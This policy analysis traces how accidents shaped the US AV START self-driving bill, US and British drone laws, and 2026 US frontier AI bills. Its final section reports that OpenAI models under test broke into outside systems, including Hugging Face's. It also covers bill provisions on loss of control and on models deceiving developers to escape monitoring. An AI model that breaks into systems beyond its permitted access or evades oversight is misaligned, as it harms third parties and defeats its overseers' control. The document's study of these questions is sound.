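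AV START stayed off the floor through the spring. In the summer its supporters tried to attach it to the aviation reauthorization, which Congress had to pass by the end of September. In July, more than 100 organizations, including General Motors and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, asked Congress to make the bill a priority. A coalition of 65 health, consumer and street-safety groups wrote to oppose it that month, according to Streetsblog USA's *Senators Want to Sneak Safety Exemptions for Self-Driving Cars Into Law* (2018). Bloomberg reported on September 18 that Thune had decided to leave the bill out, according to Transportation for America's *Fundamentally flawed bill to govern automated vehicles springs back to life* (2018). The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 passed without it.

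On December 3, during the session after the midterm elections, the committee's staff released a new draft. The next table compares it with the version the committee reported on November 28, 2017, before the accident. The last column gives the date of a letter that asked for each change.

| Subject | Pre-accident draft | December 2018 draft | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date for preemption | None | None | March 14 |
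| State traffic laws | No explicit protection | Explicitly protected | March 14 |
| Caps on exempt cars | Up to 80,000 a year for each exemption | Up to 80,000 a year for each manufacturer | March 14 |
| Level 2 cars | No safety reports | Safety reports required | March 14 |
| Forced arbitration over deaths and injuries | Allowed | Barred until a federal standard covers the feature at issue | March 2 |
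| Pedestrians and cyclists | Reports cover detection of objects in general | Reports must cover pedestrians and cyclists by name | March 19 |

Most of the additions answered complaints that critics had put in writing before the crash. The clause on pedestrians and cyclists, which the Los Angeles Times (2018) connected to Herzberg's death, is the clearest candidate for a change that the accident caused. The staff's summary listed it under the heading "Requires vision test", but the text only required manufacturers to report on how their cars detected people. The Secretary still could not keep a car off the road because of a poor report.

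The draft also required the Secretary to start writing federal standards based on the nine report subjects but set no deadline for finishing them. That left the five senators' main complaint unresolved. Markey said he could not support the bill without "a meaningful sunset".

The changes on lawsuits were meant to win over the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Thune had called the lawyers a "big part of the equation" in getting Democrats to agree. On the Monday the draft came out, the association said it could support the language on arbitration and state lawsuits. By Friday it opposed the bill because of other new sections, Courtney reports in *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the lead Democratic sponsor of the House bill, also rejected the draft and objected that nobody had consulted the House.

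AV START's last chance was to pass as part of a year-end spending bill, but the Senate passed a temporary spending bill without it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018) reported on December 21 that Thune had confirmed that week that AV START was dead. Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, so the bill's sponsors would have had to start again with a less friendly majority there.

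### How much the crash mattered

Opposition to the bill predated the crash. The Senate had failed to pass it by unanimous consent four months earlier, and the dispute over preemption that the five senators raised in their letter was still unresolved in December. The bill kept its majority after the crash and, according to *Reason*, would almost certainly have passed if it had reached the floor.

The sources disagree about what stopped the bill. Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018) mostly blames a late campaign by trial lawyers. It also cites limited Senate floor time. The majority leader would not spend that time on a bill without an agreement to limit debate, so a few holds were enough to stop it. *Reason* gives the crash more weight, saying it made cautious senators wary and amplified critics' concerns.

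The most likely explanation is that the crash made a delayed bill harder to rescue. In February Thune was willing to hold a floor debate if necessary, but the debate never took place. After the crash in March, opponents could ask colleagues to wait for the NTSB, which did not finish until the next Congress. As Birkland would expect, the opponents only had to delay the bill until it expired.

AV START might have failed even without the crash. Thune did not satisfy the senators on preemption even after nine months of concessions, and trial lawyers had their own reasons to oppose the bill. The case is therefore better evidence of how stalled bills fail than of how accidents affect bills that are on course to pass.

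### What the investigators found

The NTSB adopted its report in November 2019. Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its classification of her switched among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, so avoiding a collision in an emergency was largely up to the operator, who was looking at a phone.

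The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Safety self-assessments were voluntary at the time. The board recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit one before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate the submissions.

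The pre-accident draft of AV START came closer than anything else in Congress to what the investigators later recommended. It would have required companies to file a safety evaluation report when they began testing, and the Secretary to review it. Blocking the bill therefore also blocked these requirements.

The report would probably not have saved Herzberg, though. The duty began 90 days after enactment, so even if the president had signed the bill in the week before Christmas 2017, the duty would have begun around the date of the crash. The bill also let companies that were only testing certify that some of the subjects did not apply to them. None of the subjects dealt directly with how a company supervised its test operators, and poor supervision was one of the main failures in Tempe.

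The larger exemptions would have made no difference in Tempe, because Uber was testing a modified version of an ordinary car. Preemption might have made it harder for Arizona to do what the NTSB wanted, which was to make companies apply for permission to test and explain how they would manage the risks. Under the pre-accident draft, a company could have argued that such conditions regulated the performance of its driving system, which the draft barred states from doing. The December draft explicitly protected state laws on operating vehicles, which would have given Arizona a better answer to that argument.

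### Rules without a statute

After the bill died, states remained the main regulators of self-driving cars, and NHTSA used the powers it already had. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, with the most serious due within a day. The safety groups had asked Congress for crash reporting in March 2018, and NHTSA required it three years later without a new law. But an agency can loosen its own order more easily than Congress can amend a statute, and in 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days.

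An accident in California tested both the state's rules and the federal order. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless operations nationwide.

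In its first reports to NHTSA, Cruise did not disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully. It later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

California could suspend the permits because it had a licensing system for self-driving cars. Consumer advocates had warned in early 2018 that AV START would override the state's safety rules, including its requirement for backup drivers during testing. It is uncertain whether courts would have treated a permit as a rule about a car's performance or about its operation, but the bill would have given Cruise a reason to challenge the suspension.

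Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring driverless operators to get state authorization, and the requirement took effect in May 2026. *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) describes the law alongside two mishaps from that spring, in which one Waymo car tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane and another entered floodwater. The legislature had passed the law a year before either mishap. In August 2026, states were still writing rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits, according to Chenoweth's *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026).

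Supporters of AV START can fairly say that its failure left the country without a federal law on the safety of self-driving cars. When the Senate dropped the bill in 2018, Hilary Cain of Toyota called it "a missed opportunity" and predicted that people would look back years later and shake their heads. Companies did not need the bill to start carrying passengers, because a robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet the existing standards without an exemption. Robotaxis therefore reached the public without the safety reports that the bill would have made mandatory. Axios' *Breaking the logjam in Congress over self-driving cars* said the voluntary reports resembled "glossy marketing exercises".

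AV START would not necessarily have produced strong federal standards by now. It would have required NHTSA to start writing rules but not to finish them, and it would have kept states from filling the gaps in the meantime. Congress might have amended the law after the Cruise accident, as it amended the 2018 aviation law after the 737 MAX crashes. Otherwise, the preemption clause would have been a case of lock-in.

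### The bills of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Representative Vince Fong of California introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would create a federal framework for driverless trucks and override conflicting state rules.

The main successor to the 2017 bills is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. Robert Latta of Ohio, who had managed the original bill on the House floor, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released it in January as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before formal introduction. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

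Compared with the 2017 bills, the new one keeps the loosening provisions and asks for more evidence of safety:

- *Exemptions.* The 2017 House bill stopped at 100,000 exempt vehicles a year. Proposals before the House committee in early 2026 would have raised the limit from 2,500 to 90,000 for each manufacturer. The SELF DRIVE Act would also let companies build cars without steering wheels or other manual controls.
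- *Preemption.* The bill would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports.
- *Safety evidence.* Before selling each version of its driving system, a company would have to complete a *safety case*, which sets out the system's hazards, limits and claimed performance. The 2017 Senate bill asked for a report on each subject.
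- *Crashes.* Companies would report crashes and miles driven to a national database, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). This would put a version of NHTSA's 2021 order into law.

A House subcommittee approved the bill on February 10 by 12 votes to 11, whereas the 2017 bill had passed by voice vote. FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. Latta argued that the bill would supply national standards where none existed, according to Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026).

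Two related bills had more support. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, a broader vehicle safety bill, 48 to 1 on May 21. According to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* (2026), it was expected to become part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation bill that the House transportation committee approved the same month. The larger bill contains a federal framework for driverless trucks. It doesn't cover driverless cars because the transportation committee handles the operation of commercial trucks, while Energy and Commerce handles the design and safety of cars, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

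None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Safety groups said the transportation bill would allow a rapid rollout of untested vehicles, and after Democrats won the House in November, critics asked them to abandon it. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen of Washington, who will probably chair the transportation committee, refused to start from scratch because there was not enough time. If the bill has not passed by January 3, 2027, it will die, but the next one will probably reuse much of its text.

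NHTSA is meanwhile pursuing some of the same goals through regulation. In June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In July NHTSA's head said the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026). If both changes take effect, companies will need far fewer of the exemptions that Congress has argued over since 2017. In response to recent mishaps, the administration is also working on standards for how self-driving cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Under existing law those standards would preempt differing state standards on the same aspects of performance, so NHTSA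 could bring about some preemption without a new act of Congress.

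## Drone laws in the United States and Britain

Congress never passed AV START, so nobody can know how long its preemption clause would have lasted. But in 2012, shortly before cheap camera drones went on sale, Congress did restrict regulators by barring the FAA from writing rules for model aircraft. It did not repeal the ban until 2018. British ministers could change the flying rules for drones by order, and did so within three months of the closure of Gatwick Airport in December 2018. The new police powers they wanted required an act of Parliament, which did not pass until 2021.

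### The ban on model aircraft rules

The FAA had left hobbyists alone for decades. It published voluntary guidelines for model aircraft in 1981. In 2007 it imposed mandatory rules on commercial operators of unmanned aircraft but exempted hobbyists.

Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which President Barack Obama signed on February 14, 2012, turned this habit into a legal prohibition. Under the *Special Rule for Model Aircraft*, the FAA could not issue "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if the aircraft met five conditions:

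- Its owner flew it strictly for recreation.
- The flyer followed the safety guidelines of a nationwide hobby organization and flew within its program.
- It weighed no more than 55 pounds, unless it had passed a special inspection program.
- It gave way to manned aircraft and did not interfere with them.
- The flyer notified the airport and its control tower before flying within five miles of an airport.

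The flyer also had to keep the aircraft in sight. The FAA could still take action against anyone who endangered other aircraft.

Congress meant the exemption to benefit model flyers, whose main US association, the Academy of Model Aeronautics, had lobbied for it. The Academy's magazine, Model Aviation (2012), credited the result partly to more than 90,000 letters that members had sent to Congress. The Senate's version would also have covered academic use. According to the conference report excerpted in Thompson Coburn's *FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012* (2024), House and Senate negotiators limited the exemption to hobby flying and added the duties to give way and to notify airports.

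The clause suited club members who built their own model airplanes and flew them at known fields. It became a problem because Congress defined the exempt group mainly by why people flew. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a camera drone that a beginner could fly out of the box. A wedding photographer and a hobbyist could now fly identical drones over the same park, but the FAA could write rules only for the photographer.

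### Registration and *Taylor v. Huerta*

Pilots reported 238 drone sightings to the FAA in 2014 and more than 650 in about the first seven months of 2015. Many of these reports were unconfirmed, but firefighting crews in the western states had to ground their aircraft several times because of drones.

In June 2014, after receiving many inquiries about the scope of section 336, the FAA (2014) published an interpretation of the clause. It argued that rules for all aircraft, such as limits on the use of certain airspace, could still apply to hobbyists. Four years later the agency was still reviewing this interpretation, according to the D.C. Circuit (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington.

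In October 2015 the FAA announced it was reconsidering drone registration, and it published a rule eight weeks later. Anyone who owned a drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds had to give the FAA their name and addresses, pay $5 and put an identification number on the drone. Owners who failed to register risked fines and up to three years in prison. About 760,000 hobbyists registered, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*.

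John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule. On May 19, 2017, the D.C. Circuit struck it down for hobbyists. The opinion, by Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, rejected two arguments from the FAA:

- *The duty to register was old.* Federal law had long required owners to register "aircraft", and the FAA said it had merely stopped making an exception for models. Kavanaugh replied that the agency had never applied the duty to model aircraft, and that the rule created a new process, new obligations and new penalties.
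- *The rule improved safety.* The FAA pointed to the 2012 Act's general aim of improving aviation safety. Kavanaugh accepted that registration might help, but held that a general aim could not override a specific ban. Congress could repeal the ban if it wished.

"Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," Kavanaugh wrote, but he did not discuss the five conditions in the opinion. Many people who bought drones in shops had no connection to a hobby organization, so they arguably fell outside the exemption. The court still struck down the rule for all model aircraft, which made the ban broader in practice than a close reading of its text might have.

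Taylor also challenged the FAA's restrictions on model aircraft around Washington, but he filed after the 60-day deadline, so the court left the restrictions in place without ruling on whether section 336 allowed them.

### The repairs of 2017 and 2018

On September 21, 2017, four months after the ruling, a hobbyist's drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York. The helicopter landed safely with a dented rotor blade. Investigators recovered one of the drone's motors and traced the buyer by its serial number. The operator had deliberately flown the drone miles out of sight, so section 336 did not protect that flight. But the NTSB also blamed the operator's incomplete knowledge of the rules, and the FAA could not require hobbyists to take a test on them.

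Congress restored the registration rule in the annual defense authorization act, which Trump signed on December 12, 2017. Congress then repealed section 336 in the FAA Reauthorization Act of October 5, 2018, the same law that loosened aircraft certification. The 2018 law required hobbyists to register, pass a knowledge test and get permission to fly near busy airports. It also expressly let the FAA write rules on remote identification, a system in which a drone broadcasts its identity and location.

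The ban was therefore law for six years and almost eight months. Its practical effect varied by subject:

| Rule | Commercial drones | Hobby drones |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required from December 2015 | Required from December 2015, void from May to December 2017 |
| Knowledge test | Required from August 2016 | Required by the 2018 Act, available from June 2021 |
| 400-foot height limit | Required from August 2016, with some exceptions | Voluntary guideline until the 2018 Act |
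| Remote identification | Final rule in January 2021 | Final rule in January 2021 |

The ban probably changed little in its first two or three years, because the FAA had chosen not to regulate hobbyists anyway. Once the agency wanted to act, the ban left it without its registration rule for almost seven months and prevented it from requiring exempt hobbyists to take a test or fly drones that broadcast their identity. Some of the delay continued after the repeal, because the FAA took more than two years to write the identification rule and pilots did not have to comply until September 2023.

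This is a clear case of lock-in, though a milder one than the missing proof of effectiveness in drug law. No disaster forced Congress to act. As National Law Review pointed out at the time, the court ruling left the FAA unable to regulate hobby drones more strictly without help from Congress. Congress could respond through two large bills that it expected to pass soon. Without Taylor's lawsuit, the registration rule might have stayed in place and hidden the problem for longer.

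### Britain's plans before Gatwick

British ministers promised a drone bill more than a year before Gatwick. In *Drones update, 27 November 2017*, Hayes (2017) told Parliament that the government would publish a draft in spring 2018. The bill would let police order a drone to land, demand registration documents and seize parts. It would also regulate safety apps that show flyers where they may fly, and the government was considering making these apps compulsory.

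No draft bill had appeared by the end of spring. Ministers instead used secondary legislation, meaning rules made under powers granted by an existing act. An order of May 2018 banned small drones from flying above 400 feet or within one kilometer of an airport's boundary. It also required owners to register and pilots to take an online test from November 2019.

In July the Department for Transport's *Taking Flight* (2018) asked the public about the contents of the bill and whether a one-kilometer restricted zone around airports was enough. The department had considered a five-kilometer zone and rectangular zones along the paths of arriving and departing aircraft. It was reluctant to affect more people than necessary, and 84 of the 93 reported near misses with drones in 2017 had happened above 400 feet, where the new height limit already prohibited drones from flying.

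Airlines and airports replied that the zone was too small. A landing airliner usually descends at a three-degree angle, so it drops below 400 feet about 2.3 kilometers before the runway, where a drone could legally fly at the same height.

### The Gatwick closure

On the evening of December 19, 2018, Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, closed its runway after staff reported drones. Flights stopped for 30 hours, but nobody was hurt. According to BBC News' *Gatwick Airport drone attack*, the closure cancelled or delayed about 1,000 flights and affected 140,000 passengers.

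Sussex Police received 129 reports of drone activity, 109 of them from people it considered credible, including a pilot and airport police. It concluded that two drones had probably flown at the same time. The operation and investigation cost £790,000. Police ruled out 96 people of interest but never found the culprit.

Some people doubt that there was a drone. Four days after the Gatwick closure began, Jason Tingley, a senior Sussex detective, said there may not have been one, and the government blamed poor communication for the remark. sUAS News' *Gatwick drone disruption data delivers* (2023) reports that police helicopter crews watching the airport saw no drone between December 19 and December 31. A small drone is hard to spot from the air at night, which weakens that evidence. Nobody has proved beyond doubt that the drones existed or established who flew them.

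The Gatwick closure fits the definition of a focusing event only if disruption counts as harm. It was sudden and people across Britain heard about it, but it caused delays and financial losses, not deaths. The doubts made little political difference. The government published its plans on January 7, 2019, less than three weeks after the runway closed.

### The 2019 order

The Department for Transport announced a larger no-fly zone in *Taking Flight* (2019), its response to the consultation. Ministers put an order before Parliament on February 20, and it took effect on March 13, 12 weeks after the closure. The new zone covered the area in which an airport's controllers manage traffic, usually a circle with a radius of 3.7 or 4.6 kilometers. It also included strips five kilometers long and one kilometer wide at the ends of the runways.

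The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Air Navigation (Amendment) Order 2019* (2019) shows why this could happen so fast. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 already let the government regulate air navigation by order. The order used the negative procedure, so it would become law unless either House voted against it. Officials did not have to write an impact assessment because they expected the costs to businesses to be low. They had consulted the public the previous summer, and the new shape combined ideas that the department had already considered.

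The memorandum attributes the change to both the airlines' requests and the incidents at Gatwick and Heathrow, which had a shorter drone scare in January. The dates suggest that Gatwick mainly affected the timing. The aviation regulator had not planned to review the one-kilometer zone until it had been in force for at least a year, so no earlier than the end of July 2019. The speed of the change caused problems for flyers, and the British Model Flying Association (BMFA) complained that the order contained elements the department had not told it about.

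The larger zone would not have prevented the closure. Flying a drone near Gatwick's runway was already illegal, and the law firm Bird & Bird noted that it would have been illegal even before the 2018 order. The government admitted that a larger zone would not stop a deliberate incident. The larger zone did close the gap the airlines had found in the landing path.

### The 2021 Act

The police powers required an act of Parliament because ministers could not use an air navigation order to let officers search people or homes. The bill was introduced on October 22, 2019, ten months after Gatwick, according to the UK Parliament's *Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2019). It lapsed two weeks later, when Parliament dissolved for an election.

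The government reintroduced the bill on January 9, 2020. The House of Lords finished its committee stage in February, just before the pandemic, and did not take the bill up again for 11 months. The Act became law on April 29, 2021, two years and four months after Gatwick and almost three and a half years after ministers promised a draft.

Parliamentary debate took up little of this time. After the Lords resumed work in January 2021, Parliament finished in 14 weeks, about as long as the whole 2019 order had taken. The rest of the time went on preparing the text, the election and the long pause. Bundling the drone rules with other aviation measures may also have slowed the bill. Its first two parts dealt with flight paths and air traffic control, and the government did not settle its policy on flight paths until October 2019.

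No bill text existed the day before Gatwick, so the best baseline is the government's proposals in its 2018 consultations. The next table compares them with the law after the Act, using the Department for Transport's *Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021).

| Subject | Proposals before Gatwick | Law in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly zone at airports | One kilometer from the boundary | The larger zone in the 2019 order | Carried over, made stronger |
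| Ordering a pilot to land | Broad power, including to protect people from alarm or distress | Only for specified offences | Carried over, narrowed |
| Searching premises with a warrant | For drone misuse in general | Only for specified offences | Carried over, narrowed |
| On-the-spot fines | Proposed | Included | Carried over |
| Safety apps | Possible legal duty to use them | No duty | Dropped |
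| Stopping and searching people | Under consultation, most replies opposed | Included | Added |
| Jamming or catching drones | Under consultation, outside the bill | Easier to authorize, including for prisons | Added |

The government narrowed the powers to order landings and search premises because people who answered the consultation feared that police would abuse them. It announced the decision after Gatwick, when it could easily have kept the broader versions.

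The stop-and-search power is the strongest evidence that Gatwick changed the Act. The Home Office consulted on it in September and October 2018, and most respondents thought it too intrusive for a minor threat. In February 2019, citing Gatwick, the Home Office committed to the power anyway for flights near airports. The slow process then gave ministers time to extend it to other flying offences and to smuggling into prisons.

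The counter-drone clause was less directly linked to Gatwick. Police could already authorize interference with a drone's signals to fight serious crime, but the test for serious crime required long sentences, which judges had rarely given drone offenders. The Act removed that obstacle for a list of drone offences. However, clearer legal authority would not have supplied the equipment at Gatwick, where the police were still at an early stage of assessing it and the army had to bring some in.

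Reported near misses in Britain rose from six in 2014 to 125 in 2018 and fell to 91 in 2019. The larger zone may have contributed to the fall, but publicity about Gatwick may have too. The pandemic makes the 2020 figures useless for comparison.

### Collisions and rules since 2025

In January 2025 a hobbyist's drone punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting airplane over Los Angeles during the Palisades fire. The FAA had closed the airspace, and the hobbyist had flown the drone out of sight. By then the FAA had the rulemaking powers it had lacked under section 336, but the hobbyist broke rules that already existed.

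In December 2025 Congress let trained state and local police disable threatening drones, through the SAFER SKIES Act, a section of the annual defense act. Britain had eased its own limits on such measures in 2021. In January 2026 Britain lowered the weight at which drones require the online test from 250 grams to 100 grams, again without a new act of Parliament.

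## AI bills in the US Congress before and after July 2026

On June 4, 2026, two members of the House published a draft bill covering companies that build the most capable AI models. Six weeks later, the public learned that OpenAI models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Within a week of that news, the two members were backing a rewritten bill that would let the government suspend a model. The dates and wording suggest that much of the rewriting had other causes, though the accident does seem to have strengthened the bill. No version had become law by early December.

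### The bills pending in June

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act had been before the Senate since September 2025, when Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it with Richard Blumenthal, one of the five senators who had objected to AV START. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers of the most advanced AI systems from deploying them unless they took part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

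The House draft was much broader. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It had titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and would write some existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

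The first title of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* covered frontier models, which it defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Much of its wording came from state laws, especially California's SB 53. It aimed to control "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

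The main duties were:

- *Safety framework.* Within a year, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue had to publish, and then follow, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.
- *Model reports.* A developer had to publish its risk assessments when it released a new frontier model.
- *Incident reports.* A developer had 15 days to tell the government about a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over it.
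- *Audits.* Every six months, an *independent verification organization* had to check the largest developers. This is an outside body, licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that assesses a developer's risk controls.

The auditors would check whether a company had followed the law and its own framework, and whether its precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That test leaves much to the auditor's judgment, since both the benefits and the risk are guesses, and a company could use large expected profits or medical advances to justify a serious danger.

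Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, and the US attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. But the draft gave nobody the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model because the model was dangerous. Instead, it told the Center's director to report any gaps in the agency's legal powers to Congress, with the first report due by January 2028.

The draft would also preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, including models far below the frontier threshold. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people deploy and use AI. The preemption and the framework, reporting and audit rules would all expire after three years. Preemption would begin as soon as the law took effect, but companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. States would therefore lose this power for three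 years in return for as little as two years of the main federal duties.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Weeks before the July incident, then, its sponsors already had a reason to strengthen it.

### The incident and the July bill

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing tests broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident became public through disclosures on July 16 and 21.

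On July 23 Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that it was a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The 74-page bill left out the draft's titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

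The next table compares the June draft, the last text published before the incident, with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as Obernolte introduced it.

| Subject | June draft | July bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Required, with federal rules on content optional | Required, with federal minimum rules due in 180 days | Carried over, made stronger |
| Audit of compliance | Every six months, by a licensed organization | Every year, by an independent auditor without a license | Carried over, weakened |
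| Assessment of whether precautions are adequate | Every six months, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | At least every six months, for the very largest developers only | Carried over, narrowed |
| Publishing audit reports | Not required | Required, with redactions | Added |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Carried over, made stronger |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Carried over, made stronger |
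| Suspending a model | No power | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict it | Added |
| Preemption | State laws on developing any AI model, for three years | State rules for developers on three subjects, with no end date | Narrowed, but made permanent |
| Sunset for the main federal duties | Three years | None | Dropped |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | None | Dropped |

Congress had not enacted either text, so these are changes between drafts. The July bill was stronger on emergencies and public reporting, but weaker on who needed a licensed auditor and on protecting employees who reported violations.

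### Audits and incident reports

The July bill separated the two jobs that the June draft had given to one licensed organization. A "large" developer, defined as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise and could have no financial stake in the company, but would not need a license.

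Only a "very large" developer, meaning one with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would need a licensed organization to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Franklin defended the approach as targeted, arguing that the risks come from a handful of companies. A company below those thresholds with a dangerous model would have to show that it followed its own plan but not that the plan was adequate, although the new federal minimum rules for frameworks would partly make up for this.

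The assessments also had no fixed starting date. The duty would begin a year after the government first licensed an organization able to take a client, so it would never begin if no suitable organization applied. The June draft set a fixed one-year deadline, which might have been impossible to meet. Both texts gave licensed organizations broad immunity from lawsuits if a catastrophe followed. That protection could attract auditors to a new and risky business, but it also makes it less risky for them to approve too easily.

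One new clause could weaken the law over time. The July bill created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation but could not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and the bill directed the Under Secretary to take such advances into account. Yet if a dangerous model needed only half the threshold amount of computing power, Congress would have to pass a new act to cover it.

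The June draft and the July bill both counted "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident without defining it, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-ins under either. The July bill added a category for models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. It also replaced the June draft's category for any failure of a model's safeguards with one for harm from a catastrophic risk. A failed safeguard that caused only minor harm would have been reportable under the June draft, but under the July bill it would count only if it also fell into another category.

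The July bill also dropped a line requiring safety frameworks to cover the risks of a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model would get around an oversight mechanism. Instead, large developers would send the government a summary of these risks every three months, and licensed organizations would have to consider internal use when assessing the largest companies. The deletion seems unlikely to be a response to the news, because an accident during testing makes the risks of internal use more important.

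### Preemption

The July bill replaced the June draft's broad ban with a narrower one that barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause was aimed at frontier safety laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

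This ban covered a narrower subject but for a longer time. It was also less clear, because the bill barred states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposed "new substantive obligations". A court could read "new" as sparing laws already in force, although the summary suggests otherwise. Both texts kept a role for state attorneys general, who could sign up to receive reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

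The July bill's lack of a sunset clause raises the same problem as the preemption clause in AV START. Mistakes in the June draft would have expired after three years, but those in the July bill would last until Congress acted. The permanent version has some advantages, since companies and auditors might not invest much in a system that was about to expire, and a lapse would end the safety duties too. The July bill also tied preemption more closely to subjects that the federal law would regulate, but preemption would begin at once, before most of the federal duties took effect.

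### The power to suspend a model

The largest addition was section 8, which fills about 16 of the July bill's 74 pages. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
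2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding on the current facts.

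An order would cover modified copies of the model and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the original's outputs. This would stop a company from getting around an order by making a slightly different version. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

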